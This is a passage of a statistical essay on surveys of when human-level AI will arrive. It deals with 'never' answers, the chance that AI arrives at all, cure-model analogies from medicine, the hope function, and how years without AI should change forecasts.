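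Keeping F and π separate also helps to show where people disagree. Suppose Dora gives AI a 90% chance of ever arriving and, if it does, a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Emil gives it a 40% chance of ever arriving and, if it does, a 90% chance of arriving by 2050. G(2050) is 36% for both of them, so they would accept the same bets on whether AI arrives by then. But Dora expects AI to arrive after a long wait, while Emil suspects that some obstacle will never be overcome and thinks AI is close if there is no such obstacle. An argument about the speed of progress would not address Emil's main doubt. If 2050 passes without AI, Dora's probability that it will ever arrive falls only to about 84%, while Emil's falls to about 6%. These changes cannot be calculated from G(2050) alone.

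By contrast, the medians of the Forecasting Research Institute's two specialist groups differ little. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% to agreement before 2100, and their conditional median years were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

### Is π too close to 1 to matter?

When π is close to 1, the correction makes little difference to the middle of the FHI curve. With π at 0.99, the conditional mean is about two and a half months earlier than 2050, and with π at 0.95, it is about a year earlier. These shifts are small compared with the 17-year difference in the HLMI date between ESPAI's two question formats. An analyst who wants only a median, for a respondent who has little doubt that AI will eventually arrive, can therefore skip the division.

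The reply is weaker for flatter curves. The conditional median is the year in which G reaches π/2, so the correction is the time G takes to rise from π/2 to 50%. If π is 0.9, this is the time from 45% to 50%. Linear interpolation between the 20% and 50% dates on the 2023 curves in Adamczewski's comparison for AI Impacts gives about three years for HLMI and ten for FAOL. The true times are probably longer, because the curves flatten as they rise.

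For late dates, even a 5% chance that AI never arrives can make a difference of a decade or more. With π at 0.95, the conditional 90% date is the year in which G reaches 85.5%. For the FHI medians, linear interpolation between the 50% and 90% dates gives 2139, which is 11 years before the unconditional 90% date of 2150. A curve that flattens as it rises would give an even earlier year. On the FAOL curve, the same 5% doubt makes the conditional 80% date about a century earlier than the unconditional one, which is 2843.

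The size of π is also an empirical matter. The two surveys that included some form of this question did not get answers close to 1, but neither settles the value for HLMI. Caviola and Saad's 70.7% is for machines with subjective experience, which many people doubt for reasons unrelated to ability, and the Forecasting Research Institute's 80% excludes arrival after 2100. The FHI and ESPAI medians can't settle it either. Raising π from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the conditional FHI mean by only about two years, although it cuts the probability of "never" from 10% to 1%.

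## What "never" answers reveal about the chance that AI arrives at all

Because the unconditional curve G can't rise above π, a respondent who names a year for a probability p must have a π of at least p, and one who answers "never" must have a lower one. (Strictly, a curve that approaches p without ever reaching it also has no year for p, but nobody's beliefs are that finely tuned.)

We can infer little about how low π is from a single "never", but a respondent's answers at three probability levels together give a range for π. For example, someone who gives years for 10% and 50% and "never" for 90% has a π between 0.5 and 0.9.

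### The "never" box in the 2012–13 poll

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the counts needed for this calculation. For each of the three probability levels, 10%, 50% and 90%, respondents picked a year from a menu that ran from 2012 to 5000 or ticked "never". Of the 170 responses, 2 (1.2%) were "never" at the 10% level, 7 (4.1%) at the 50% level and 28 (16.5%) at the 90% level.

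A consistent respondent who ticks "never" at one level also ticks it at every higher level. If everyone was consistent and answered all three parts, the counts sort the responses into four brackets:

| Answers | Responses | π lies between |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" for 10%, 50% and 90% | 2 | 0 and 0.1 |
| A year for 10%, "never" for 50% and 90% | 5 | 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Years for 10% and 50%, "never" for 90% | 21 | 0.5 and 0.9 |
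| Years for all three | 142 | 0.9 and 1 |

Putting everyone at the bottom of their bracket gives the lowest possible average π, and putting everyone at the top gives the highest:

lower bound = (2 × 0 + 5 × 0.1 + 21 × 0.5 + 142 × 0.9) / 170 ≈ 0.82

upper bound = (2 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.5 + 21 × 0.9 + 142 × 1) / 170 ≈ 0.96.

The group's average probability that HLMI ever arrives was therefore between 82% and 96%. More than half of the width of that range comes from the 142 responses that gave a year for a 90% chance of arrival, because those answers don't show whether a respondent was 91% sure or certain. Asking for the year of a 99% chance would have narrowed the range more than any extra question about low probabilities.

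Another answer in the same questionnaire is hard to reconcile with these figures. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and 17.8% of responses, or about 30, included the option "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, that option implies a π close to zero. But only 7 responses had "never" for a 50% chance, so at least 23 of those 30 or so also gave a year for it. Some respondents may have taken the option to mean that no single method would be enough. If all 30 had meant it literally, the average π would be at most about 82%, the bottom of the range calculated from the dates.

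People with a very low π may also have ignored the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents by email and got three more answers, which gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later. They acknowledge that three answers can't settle much. The poll went to 549 people, and if we assume nothing about the 379 who didn't reply, the average π for everyone invited could be anywhere from 25% to 99%. This calculation is extreme, but it shows that the range of 82% to 96% describes only the people who answered.

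### What the published averages leave out

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their medians and means. The median year for a 10% chance of AI, 2022, is therefore based on 168 answers, the median for a 50% chance, 2040, on 163, and the median for a 90% chance, 2075, on 142. The three groups of respondents differ slightly, and each is more confident than the one before it that AI will arrive.

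Leaving out the "never" answers hardly affects the 10% and 50% years, but it matters more at 90%. If we count "never" as later than any date, the middle of all 170 answers falls about 60% of the way through the 142 dated ones, so the median would probably be later than 2075. Only about half of the 142, or roughly 42% of everyone who replied, gave 2075 or an earlier year. Most respondents were therefore probably not 90% sure of HLMI by 2075, although the paper concludes that experts think it very likely, "with 90% probability", by then.

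The means are far more sensitive. The published mean for a 90% chance is 2183. Counting each of the 28 "never" answers as the year 5000, the last on the menu, would raise it to 2647.

Others who repeat the results tend to leave out the counts. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a summary page, gives the medians for each group but not the "never" answers. A reader who sees only 2022, 2040 and 2075 would naturally assume that the typical respondent had little doubt that AI would arrive and that the others disagreed only about when.

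### 41% "never" in 2006

An earlier poll drew far more "never" answers. In 2006, a conference at Dartmouth College called AI@50 marked half a century since the workshop that gave the field its name. The participants included many prominent AI researchers, some graduate students and a few theoreticians, and they answered multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices. The organizers never published the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed a selection. One question asked for the earliest time at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence:

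| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

This question doesn't mention probabilities, so "never" is harder to interpret. If participants chose it when they thought AI was less likely than not to arrive, their π was below 0.5, and the comparable share in the later poll is the 4.1% who chose "never" for a 50% chance. On that reading, the average π at AI@50 was between 30% and 80%, entirely below the range for 2012–13. But a participant who picked the most likely of the five answers could choose "never" with a π of 0.7, if she gave each of the other four less than a 30% chance.

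The gap probably has several causes. "Every other aspect of human intelligence" could include consciousness or emotion, while the later poll asked only for a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Wording had a large effect even within AI@50. Asked when we would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, 21% said never, compared with 14% when asked about the brain's architecture. The participants also differed. Nearly half of the responses in 2012–13 came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and few people who attend such conferences think it is impossible.

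*Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the AI@50 result as 82% expecting "more than 50 years (>2056) or never". Merging the two answers is convenient in a table of dates, but it obscures an even split between respondents who expected AI to take more than 50 years and those who expected it never to arrive.

### Surveys without a "never" box

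ESPAI does not offer "never" as an option. In the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), respondents in the fixed-probabilities format see three blank fields, each followed by the word "years". The questionnaire has no question about whether HLMI will ever exist. A respondent who doubts that it will has to type "never" into a field meant for a number, enter a very large number, or leave the field blank.

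Few people typed "never", and we can estimate how many did from the published means. In the 2023 data, each "never" was entered as 100 million years. (For 2022, Grace and colleagues used the largest number that any other respondent had given.) About 387 people gave fixed-probabilities answers for FAOL in 2023, so each "never" adds about 258,000 years to the mean. Adamczewski's analysis for AI Impacts lists mean waits of 508,000 years for a 10% chance, 784,000 for 50% and about a million for 90%, which are close to what two, three and four "never" answers would produce. For HLMI, with about 857 people, the mean of 457,000 years at 90% fits four such answers, and the means at 10% and 50% are far too small to include even one.

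These counts are inferred, since a respondent who typed a number of similar size would have the same effect. If they are right, about 1% of respondents answered "never" for a 90% chance of FAOL and about 0.5% for HLMI, compared with 16.5% in the poll that had a box to tick. Applying the bracket method to FAOL gives an average π between 89% and 99%.

AI made great progress between 2012 and 2023, so some of the drop may reflect a real change in opinion. But ESPAI's stricter milestones should have had the opposite effect.

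The blank fields are a more likely cause. A respondent with a π of 0.8 can enter years for 10% and 50% but has no year to enter for 90%. If she leaves that field empty, her whole answer drops out of the analysis, because Grace and colleagues excluded incomplete answers. Across all the milestones in 2023, they excluded 568 such answers from 185 participants. Nobody knows how many of those came from doubters, but the rule removes people whose π is below 0.9 and who followed the instructions.

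In the fixed-years format, the closest answer to "never" is 0%. In 2023, at least 15% of respondents given this format put the chance of FAOL within 50 years at 0%. This answer is compatible with any π, because someone who expects full automation in 200 years and someone who thinks it impossible would both write 0% for all three horizons. Any gamma curve that stays near zero for 50 years fits those answers almost perfectly, so the later part of the curve depends on where the fitting routine stops.

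Fixed-years answers do give a lower bound on π, because the chance that AI ever arrives can't be less than the chance that it arrives by the last date asked about. The average answers were 54.6% for HLMI within 40 years and 24.7% for FAOL within 50 years, so the average π was between 54.6% and 100% for HLMI and between 24.7% and 100% for FAOL.

### Can three dates determine π?

When a respondent names three years and no "never", we can fit π along with the rest of the curve. Fitting a log-normal to the FHI medians this way gives the π of about 0.913 mentioned earlier and a conditional median near 2047.

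Other curves pass through the same points with π equal to 1, among them a two-piece log-normal, which has one spread before the median and another after it. With waits counted from 2011, its quantiles follow

ln(wait) = ln(39) + s × z,

where z is the standard normal quantile, s is 0.648 below the median and s is 0.992 above it. Its long right tail takes up the probability that the other curve assigns to "never".

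| Year | Log-normal, π = 0.913 | Two-piece log-normal, π = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% |
| 2100 | 85% | 80% |
| 2150 | 90% | 90% |
| 2250 | 91% | 97% |
| 2500 | 91% | 99% |

Up to 2150, the curves are never far apart. They separate only in the years that the survey didn't ask about.

Other families give other values of π. Each row below passes through all three FHI medians:

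| Conditional curve | π | Chance by 2250 | 90% date, if AI ever arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.900 | 90% | 2068 |
| Weibull | 0.900 | 90% | 2072 |
| Gamma | 0.901 | 90% | 2079 |
| Log-normal | 0.913 | 91% | 2091 |
| Log-logistic | 0.923 | 92% | 2093 |
| Two-piece log-normal | 1 | 97% | 2150 |

In each of the top five rows, π is just above 0.9 only because it compensates for a tail that is too short, as it did with the normal curve earlier. The thinner the family's tail, the closer π comes to 0.9. These similar values therefore result from the analyst's choice of curve and are not evidence of what the respondent believes.

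For the same reason, more dates can't fully determine π. Suppose a respondent adds that she gives AI a 97% chance by 2250. That rules out the top five rows, but a curve that levels off at 98% would fit her answers as well as one that rises to 100%. Any finite set of dates shows only that π is somewhere between the largest probability she has given a date for and 1.

### The same problem in medicine

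Medical statisticians have worked on this difficulty since at least 1952, when Joseph Berkson and Robert Gage modeled cancer patients as a mixture of the cured and the uncured. In 1982, Vernon Farewell extended these cure models, whose formula matches G = πF, so that the chance of cure could depend on a patient's characteristics.

Suppose a trial follows patients for five years and 40% have not relapsed by the end. All of them may be cured, or some may relapse later. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) explains that doctors can't distinguish a cured patient from an uncured one who has not relapsed by the end of the study. To estimate the cured share reliably, a trial must last long enough for nearly all the uncured patients to relapse. In a timeline survey, the last probability or year in the question corresponds to the last day of the trial.

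*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* distinguishes two senses in which data can identify the cured share. In the first, the analyst assumes a family for the uncured patients, such as the Weibull, gamma or log-normal, and only one value of the cured share is then mathematically possible. This is why each of the standard families above gives its own single value of π. In the second, the data must extend far enough to show where the curve levels off. Three survey answers can meet the first requirement while falling far short of the second.

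Doctors often look for a plateau, a long flat stretch at the end of the survival curve, and take its height as the cured share. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging the plateau by eye can overestimate that share. The participant in the 2011 online discussion took a similar risk by inferring π from a 90% date, with no later point to show whether the curve had flattened.

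Statisticians can sometimes correct for a trial that ended too early. *Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) assumes that the uncured patients' relapse times have a heavy tail, and uses extreme value theory to correct for the relapses the study missed. An analyst could do the same with survey answers, but the estimate of π would then depend on an assumption about the tail. In medicine, longer studies of similar patients can test such an assumption, but no comparable record exists for a respondent's beliefs about the 23rd century.

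Surveys do have one big advantage over trials, though, because a respondent can state her π directly, while a patient can't tell her doctor whether she is cured.

### "Never" in a group's curve

Doubters limit how high the mean curve can rise. Each respondent's curve levels off at their own π, so the mean curve levels off at the average π. For Müller and Bostrom's respondents, that average is between 82% and 96%. If it is below 90%, the mean curve has no 90% date. The ESPAI mean curves, by contrast, rise to 100% because every gamma curve in the average does.

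The median curve levels off at the median π, so it can hide the views of a large minority. Suppose three of five respondents are certain that AI will arrive eventually and give it a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, following the curve t²/(t² + 30²). The other two think it impossible. The mean curve reaches 50% after 67 years and never rises above 60%. The median curve is identical to the majority's, reaching 50% after 30 years and approaching 100%. If one of the three also came to think AI impossible, the median would drop to 0% for every year.

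When the majority disagree about dates, the doubters shift the median towards the later forecasts, but they can't lower the highest probability it reaches until they make up half of the group. At AI@50, 41% answered "never", and a median curve for that group might well have risen to 100%.

The group's conditional curve, as the section on conversion showed, weights each respondent by π. Bayes' rule explains the weights. Treat the mean curve as the belief of someone who picks one of n respondents at random and adopts that person's view. Before she learns anything, each respondent has a probability of 1/n of being the one to trust. Now suppose she learns that AI will arrive at some time. Respondent i gave that a probability of πᵢ, so

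P(i | AI arrives) = (1/n) πᵢ / [(1/n) Σ πⱼ] = πᵢ / Σ πⱼ.

Someone who gave arrival a 90% chance counts nine times as much as someone who gave it 10%. A respondent with a π of zero thinks AI will never arrive, so she has no conditional curve, and the formula can be computed without one.

Equal weights lead to a contradiction. Dora and Emil, from the earlier example, both gave AI a 36% chance of arriving by 2050. Their average π and the simple average of their conditional probabilities are both 65%. Multiplying these averages gives a 42% chance of arrival by 2050, although both said 36%. With the correct weights, the conditional probability is 36/65, or about 55%, and multiplying it by 65% gives 36%.

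Müller and Bostrom dropped the "never" answers, which in terms of the same rule gives those respondents a weight of zero and everyone else a weight of one. These weights produce the right conditional curve only if every respondent is certain either that AI will arrive or that it won't. But 21 of the 28 responses without a year for 90% had years for both 10% and 50%. Those respondents thought arrival more likely than not, so their answers should still count substantially toward the estimate of when it would happen. The remaining respondents' dates aren't conditional either, because they still reflect smaller doubts about whether AI will arrive.

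### Asking for π directly

A survey can avoid most of these problems with two questions. The first is, "How likely is it that HLMI will exist at any time in the future, however distant?" Anyone who answers more than 0% then sees the second, "Suppose that it will exist at some time. By what year would you give it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing?"

Suppose a respondent answers 80% to the first question, and 2035, 2050 and 2090 to the second. Multiplying the second question's probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 8% by 2035, 40% by 2050 and 72% by 2090, with 20% for never. In the usual format, she would have named years for 10% and 50% and ticked "never" for 90%, or left it blank, and an analyst would have known only that her π was between 0.5 and 0.9. In the new format, all her dates are finite, and a gamma or log-normal is at least the right kind of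 curve to fit to them, since F rises to 100%.

Before asking what would follow from HLMI, both Müller and Bostrom and the AI Impacts questionnaire already tell respondents to assume that it will exist at some point. They don't include this assumption when they ask for the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel does include it, although it counts only arrival before 2100.

One weakness of this design is that people who think AI is nearly impossible may never have considered when it would arrive if they were wrong, so their conditional dates could be close to guesses. This barely affects the group's curve, because a respondent with a π of 1% has only a hundredth of the weight of someone who is certain AI will arrive. A more serious worry is that people are bad at telling high probabilities apart. The difference between 95% and 99.9% matters for the far tail, but many respondents will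 write whichever round number comes to mind. The answers for π may also be as sensitive to wording as the dates are. Finally, no outcome can show that "never" was right, so nobody can score a low π as a success.

Some respondents may also ignore the supposition and give the same years they would have given without it. The organizers could catch this by also asking for the unconditional probability by a given year. If the respondent above answers 50% for 2050, she has probably treated the two questions as the same, because her other answers imply 40%. The organizers could also randomly assign half of the sample to the two-question design and half to the usual one with a "never" box. The average unconditional probability for any year should then be the same in both halves, apart from sampling error, and any large difference would measure how much the new format changes the answers.

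## How the estimate changes as years pass without AI

Survey answers describe what people believe when they reply. Every later year without AI is some evidence that AI will never arrive, because such a year is certain if AI never arrives and less than certain if it eventually does. A puzzle about a lost letter shows how much that evidence should change the estimate.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe someone searching a desk for a letter. An assistant puts letters in the desk 80% of the time and otherwise leaves them somewhere else. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. The searcher opens the drawers one at a time. After each empty drawer, how likely is it that the letter is in the desk, and how likely is it to be in the next drawer?

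Both answers are hope functions. Let L₀ be the starting probability that the letter is in the desk, n the number of drawers and i the number already found empty. If the letter is in the desk, the first i drawers are all empty with probability (n − i)/n. If it is elsewhere, they are certain to be empty. Bayes' rule then gives the long-term hope:

Lᵢ = [L₀ × (n − i)/n] / [L₀ × (n − i)/n + (1 − L₀)] = L₀(n − i) / (n − iL₀).

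A letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of the n − i unopened drawers, so the short-term hope is

Sᵢ = Lᵢ / (n − i) = L₀ / (n − iL₀).

With eight drawers and an L₀ of 0.8, these simplify to (8 − i)/(10 − i) and 1/(10 − i).

| Empty drawers | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

The long-term hope falls with each empty drawer while the short-term hope rises, until the two are equal at the last drawer. Falk and her colleagues describe a geneticist whose dean had said he might telephone between ten and eleven. By half past ten, the geneticist was losing confidence that the dean would call, but he was also increasingly nervous about putting another bottle of fruit flies to sleep, in case the phone rang while he was examining them. Both reactions were justified, because the probability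 that the dean would call at all had fallen while the probability that he would call in the next few minutes had risen.

### What people say about the desk

Most people don't recognize that long-term hope falls while short-term hope rises. Falk and colleagues gave the desk problem, and an equivalent one about a late-night bus, to 61 psychology undergraduates and high-school seniors. Each participant answered one question about each kind of hope, giving numbers for one and saying only whether the probability had gone up, gone down or stayed the same for the other. Thirty-five participants had long-term hope falling and 27 had short-term hope rising, but only 12 had both, and nobody gave a correct set of numbers.

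Two-thirds of the answers held constant a probability that should have changed. Some participants kept the long-term probability fixed, like the one who wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept each drawer at 10%, so the long-term probability fell by ten percentage points with each empty drawer, which is too fast. The researchers think many participants treated the probability as a property of the desk rather than a description of what the searcher knows. A little training in statistics may have made things worse. Students learn that coin flips are independent, and some applied that lesson to the drawers, even though finding one empty changes the probabilities for the rest.

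Another student, whom the researchers didn't count among the 61, solved both problems by picturing the 20% as two extra hiding places. The researchers turned this idea into a new version of the puzzle, in which the letter is certain to be in a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. The mathematics is the same, yet 18 of 54 new participants got it right. In a second survey of 109 people, 44% gave the correct long-term answers and 67% the correct short-term ones.

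The improvement did not carry over to the original bus problem, which all 163 people in these two surveys then tried and none solved. The researchers suggest that the bus story has no obvious counterpart to the locked drawers. An equivalent version would need a bus that is certain to come by 12:20 and passengers who give up at midnight.

A commenter on *hope function*, a post that introduced an online transcript of the paper, doubts that the participants believed their answers. Someone who claims that the chance of a bus is still 50% at 11:59 might refuse to bet on it. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a study of behavior. But timeline surveys, like the experiment, collect stated numbers, and the experiment suggests that people who retake a survey years later may not adjust properly for the years that have passed without AI.

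### From drawers to years

For AI, the years are the drawers, and "never" takes the place of the locked ones. The probability that AI arrives at some time but not by year t is π − G(t), and the probability that it has not arrived by year t is 1 − G(t). Dividing the first by the second gives

P(ever arrives | not by t) = (π − G(t)) / (1 − G(t)).

The same result is easier to follow as odds. Since G(t) = πF(t), the odds that AI will ever arrive are

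[π / (1 − π)] × [1 − F(t)].

The odds that AI will ever arrive start at π to 1 − π, and years without AI multiply them by the probability that it would have taken this long if it was coming. *Diminishing Hopes*, a page on the mathematics website Cut the Knot, includes a solution to the desk problem that works this way. The odds that the letter is in the desk start at 4 to 1. Half the drawers are found empty, which halves the odds to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

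For a year that the survey asked about, the calculation needs no fitted curve. The imaginary respondent who gave all the FHI medians put a 50% chance on arrival by 2050. If 2050 passes without AI, π, her probability that AI ever arrives, falls from 0.9 to 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, or from 0.95 to 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, depending on where it started.

If her initial probability π that AI will ever arrive was 1, it doesn't fall at all. Falk and her co-authors illustrate this case with Sherlock Holmes, who is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl and smashes them one by one. However many turn out to be empty, he stays certain as long as one remains. Fitting an ordinary gamma curve sets π to 1, so an analyst who uses one also stays certain that AI will arrive, however many years pass without it.

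The first application to AI came in *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, the 2011 online discussion in which a participant fitted a normal curve to the FHI medians. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who also transcribed the desk paper, began with the simpler assumption that AI has a 90% chance of ever arriving and that the date is equally likely to fall anywhere from 2000 to 2100. The probability that it ever arrives is then still 89% after 11 years without AI, just under 82% after 50, and 47% after 90. After that it falls faster, to 15% after 98 years and zero after 100.

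Gwern argued, in response to people who mock old predictions, that AI's absence so far should barely lower forecasters' belief that it will come, unless they were confident it would come early in the period. The arithmetic supports this, but only for forecasters who spread their probability widely over time. Someone in 1970 who was 90% sure that AI would arrive, and who put nine-tenths of that probability before 1990, should have been only 47% sure by 1990.

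### How much the curve matters

The even spread fits the FHI answers poorly, so the participant also ran the calculation with the normal curve. The table compares that naive fit and the corrected fit, both from the section on conversion, with the log-normal curve that passes through all three FHI medians when π is about 0.913. Each entry is the probability that AI ever arrives.

| No AI by | Naive normal | Corrected normal | Log-normal |
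|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| 2050 | 82% | 80% | 83% |
| 2070 | 52% | 43% | 69% |
| 2080 | 26% | 17% | 61% |
| 2099 | 2% | 1% | 44% |

On all three curves, the estimate should change little before 2030. The correction lowers the figures for 2070 and 2080 by about nine points. On the corrected curve, "never" becomes more likely than not in about 2067.

Replacing the normal curve with the log-normal makes a much bigger difference, 26 points in 2070 and 44 in 2080. The normal curve has a thin right tail, with only about a 2% chance that AI, if it was coming, would arrive after 2080, so a wait that long looks like strong evidence against π. The log-normal gives a 15% chance of such a wait, which leaves a higher probability that AI will still arrive. The survey can't justify the steep fall in the normal columns, because it didn't ask about any year between 2050 and 2150, and the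 respondents' 90% date was 2150.

### A project with several steps

Another participant suggested an exponential distribution as a more natural model of waiting, which led to a model of AI as a series of breakthroughs. The total time for such a series follows a gamma distribution, with k as the number of steps (see the section on fitting curves). The model starts in 2000, with an average total time of 50 years for any number of steps and π = 0.9.

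| No AI by | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 88% | 90% |
| 2030 | 83% | 88% |
| 2050 | 77% | 80% |
| 2070 | 69% | 61% |
| 2099 | 55% | 22% |
| 2150 | 31% | 1% |

With five steps instead of one, confidence that AI will eventually arrive falls more slowly at first and then much faster. A single step can happen in the first year or take a very long time, but five steps are unlikely to all be quick or all be slow. The standard deviation of the total time is 50/√k years for k steps, which is 50 years for one step and about 22 for five. Under the five-step model, AI is therefore unlikely to arrive early even if it will arrive eventually, so its absence in the early years is almost no evidence that it never will, while a wait of a century would be very surprising.

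This is related to the law of large numbers, as one participant suggested and another denied. The total time is 50 years multiplied by the average of k random step lengths, each divided by its expected length, and the average of many independent quantities tends to be close to its expected value.

The one-step model resembles a search "with replacement", which Falk and her co-authors also consider. In this version, the searcher forgets which drawers are empty and may open them again. Seven failures lower the probability that the letter is in the desk only to 61%, compared with 33% in a careful search. The probability of finding it on the next attempt also falls, from 10% to under 8%, because no drawer is ever ruled out. Whether the next few years look more promising after a long failure therefore depends on whether past work has reduced the remaining difficulty.

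### When does the ten-year chance start to fall?

The discussion had begun with a question about the near future. As technology improves, the probability of AI within the next ten years presumably goes up. If AI still doesn't come, is there a date after which that probability starts to go down? (The title calls this an inflection point. As one reply noted, the word for it is a maximum.)

The ten-year chance in year t is

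[G(t + 10) − G(t)] / [1 − G(t)].

It is also the product of two probabilities that move in opposite directions: that AI will ever arrive, and that it will do so within ten years if it ever does. With the corrected normal fit, they develop as follows:

| No AI by | Ever arrives | Within ten years, if ever | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 2030 | 89% | 21% | 18% |
| 2040 | 86% | 35% | 30% |
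| 2050 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 2060 | 67% | 62% | 42% |
| 2070 | 43% | 73% | 31% |
| 2080 | 17% | 81% | 14% |

The ten-year chance peaks at 42% in about 2057. Until then, the approach of the expected arrival dates raises it faster than growing doubt that AI will ever arrive lowers it. Between 2060 and 2070, the third column grows by about a sixth while the second falls by more than a third, so the ten-year chance falls. A respondent with these beliefs should therefore be more alert to AI in 2057 than in 2030, even though she will be less sure that it will ever come.

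The date and height of the peak in the ten-year chance both depend heavily on the choice of curve. The naive fit puts the peak in 2060 at 41%, so the correction hardly matters here. The log-normal puts it in the mid-2040s at only 26%, and the five-step model puts it around 2055 at 29%. Under the one-step model, the ten-year chance starts at 16% in 2000 and falls from then on. With Gwern's even spread, it keeps rising until 2090, when it reaches 47%. Each curve gives a definite peak, but three survey answers aren't enough to determine its date to within a decade.

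### Starting from 1956 instead of a survey

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, also updates on years without success, but without using anyone's forecast. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began in earnest. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has yet built AGI, which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and as cheaply. He asks what this person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

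In the simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If the chance for the first year was 1/N, then under Davidson's preferred settings the chance after n failures is

1 / (N + n).

Davidson favors an N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as the central value, based on how long other ambitious research took. With N at 300, the yearly chance has fallen from 1/300 to 1/364 after 64 years without AGI, and halving it would take 300 years. Someone who always expected AGI to be hard learns little from six decades without it, so Davidson rejects the argument that past failure makes AGI very unlikely soon. He also rejects Laplace's rule of succession, which amounts to setting N to 2, because it would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten years.

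Davidson tests a separate possibility that AGI is impossible, and here his results match the formula for π. Suppose the initial probability of "impossible" is 20%, so the odds of eventual success are 4 to 1. If AGI is possible and N is 300, the chance of 64 straight failures is 299/363, or about 82%. Those failures lower the odds to 3.3 to 1 and raise the probability of "impossible" only to 23%. With N at 10, it rises to 67%. Davidson considers so large a shift implausible and takes it as a reason to avoid high first-year chances.

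He also varies what counts as a trial, which changes how many trials a year of research contains. If every calendar year counts equally, his central chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. If the trials are increases in total research effort, it is 8%, and if they are increases in computing power, it is 15%, because he expected both to grow quickly.

Like the 2011 participants, Davidson tries models in which several steps must happen in sequence. The yearly chance again starts low and rises to a peak, but then it declines slowly. Because his model doesn't assume that the speed of each step is known, a long delay mainly suggests that the steps are harder than expected. In the gamma model the speed is fixed, so the delay changes π instead. Davidson's slow decline is the more sensible pattern for anyone unsure how hard AI is.

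A commenter on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, which explains the framework, calls the framework useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial". This objection applies more to the starting date than to the length of a trial. Davidson sets the first-trial chance by asking how likely success is over several decades, so trials of a month or a year give nearly the same result. The starting date is a matter of judgment, but with calendar-year trials and a high chance of success in the first year, moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the probability of AI by 2036 only from 9% to 12%.

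Davidson's overall estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, which drops to 4.6% if none has arrived by 2025. Much of the drop comes from the shorter window. For the same period, the corrected FHI curve gives about 15%. The two figures are based on different evidence. The FHI respondents could draw on everything they knew about the field, while Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AGI is. He acknowledges that some people consider this the most important evidence available.

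### Progress is evidence too

The hope function has the same gap. It uses the single fact that AI hasn't arrived, as if researchers spent the intervening years behind a closed door. Anyone who can see their results should multiply the odds by another factor:

P(observed progress | AI is coming but not here yet) / P(observed progress | AI never comes).

Under the corrected fit, the wait from 2011 to 2026 lowers the odds that AI eventually arrives from 9:1 (90%) to about 8.2:1 (89%). If the progress seen since 2011 is three times as likely if AI will eventually arrive as if it never will, the odds rise to about 25:1 (96%). Fairly weak evidence of progress can therefore outweigh 15 years of waiting. Later, the evidence would have to be much stronger, because by 2080 the wait alone would lower the odds to about 1:5 (17%).

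Progress can also change F by bringing the dates nearer, while waiting by itself moves them later. Under the corrected fit, the unconditional 50% date moves from 2050 to about 2053 if AI hasn't arrived by 2030. Yet between the 2016 and December 2024 waves of ESPAI, the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2042. Each wave had different respondents, but the hope function implies later dates, so a 19-year shift to an earlier one suggests that researchers were responding to what AI systems could do.

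People disagree about how much weight to give progress. One participant in 2011 thought that steady progress without major new barriers would never lower the estimate, while an unforeseen problem that nobody knew how to solve would lower it a great deal. Another listed what computers could already do, from playing chess to transcribing speech, and argued that these abilities were little evidence about general intelligence that could improve itself. The disagreement is about the denominator of the ratio. Someone who suspects that one last obstacle is different in kind from all the others would expect the same successes whether or not AI ever arrives, so her ratio is close to 1 and the successes do not offset the effect of the wait on her estimate.

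## Other conditions built into the questions

The dates in several surveys already assume that progress continues without major disruption, which is different from assuming that AI will eventually arrive. In the 2011 FHI poll, Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants to assume that "no global catastrophe halts progress". Müller and Bostrom asked theirs to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", and ESPAI uses the same words for HLMI. Grace and colleagues keep the condition in their abstract, which gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 "if science continues undisrupted", but it can easily be lost when someone quotes only the year.

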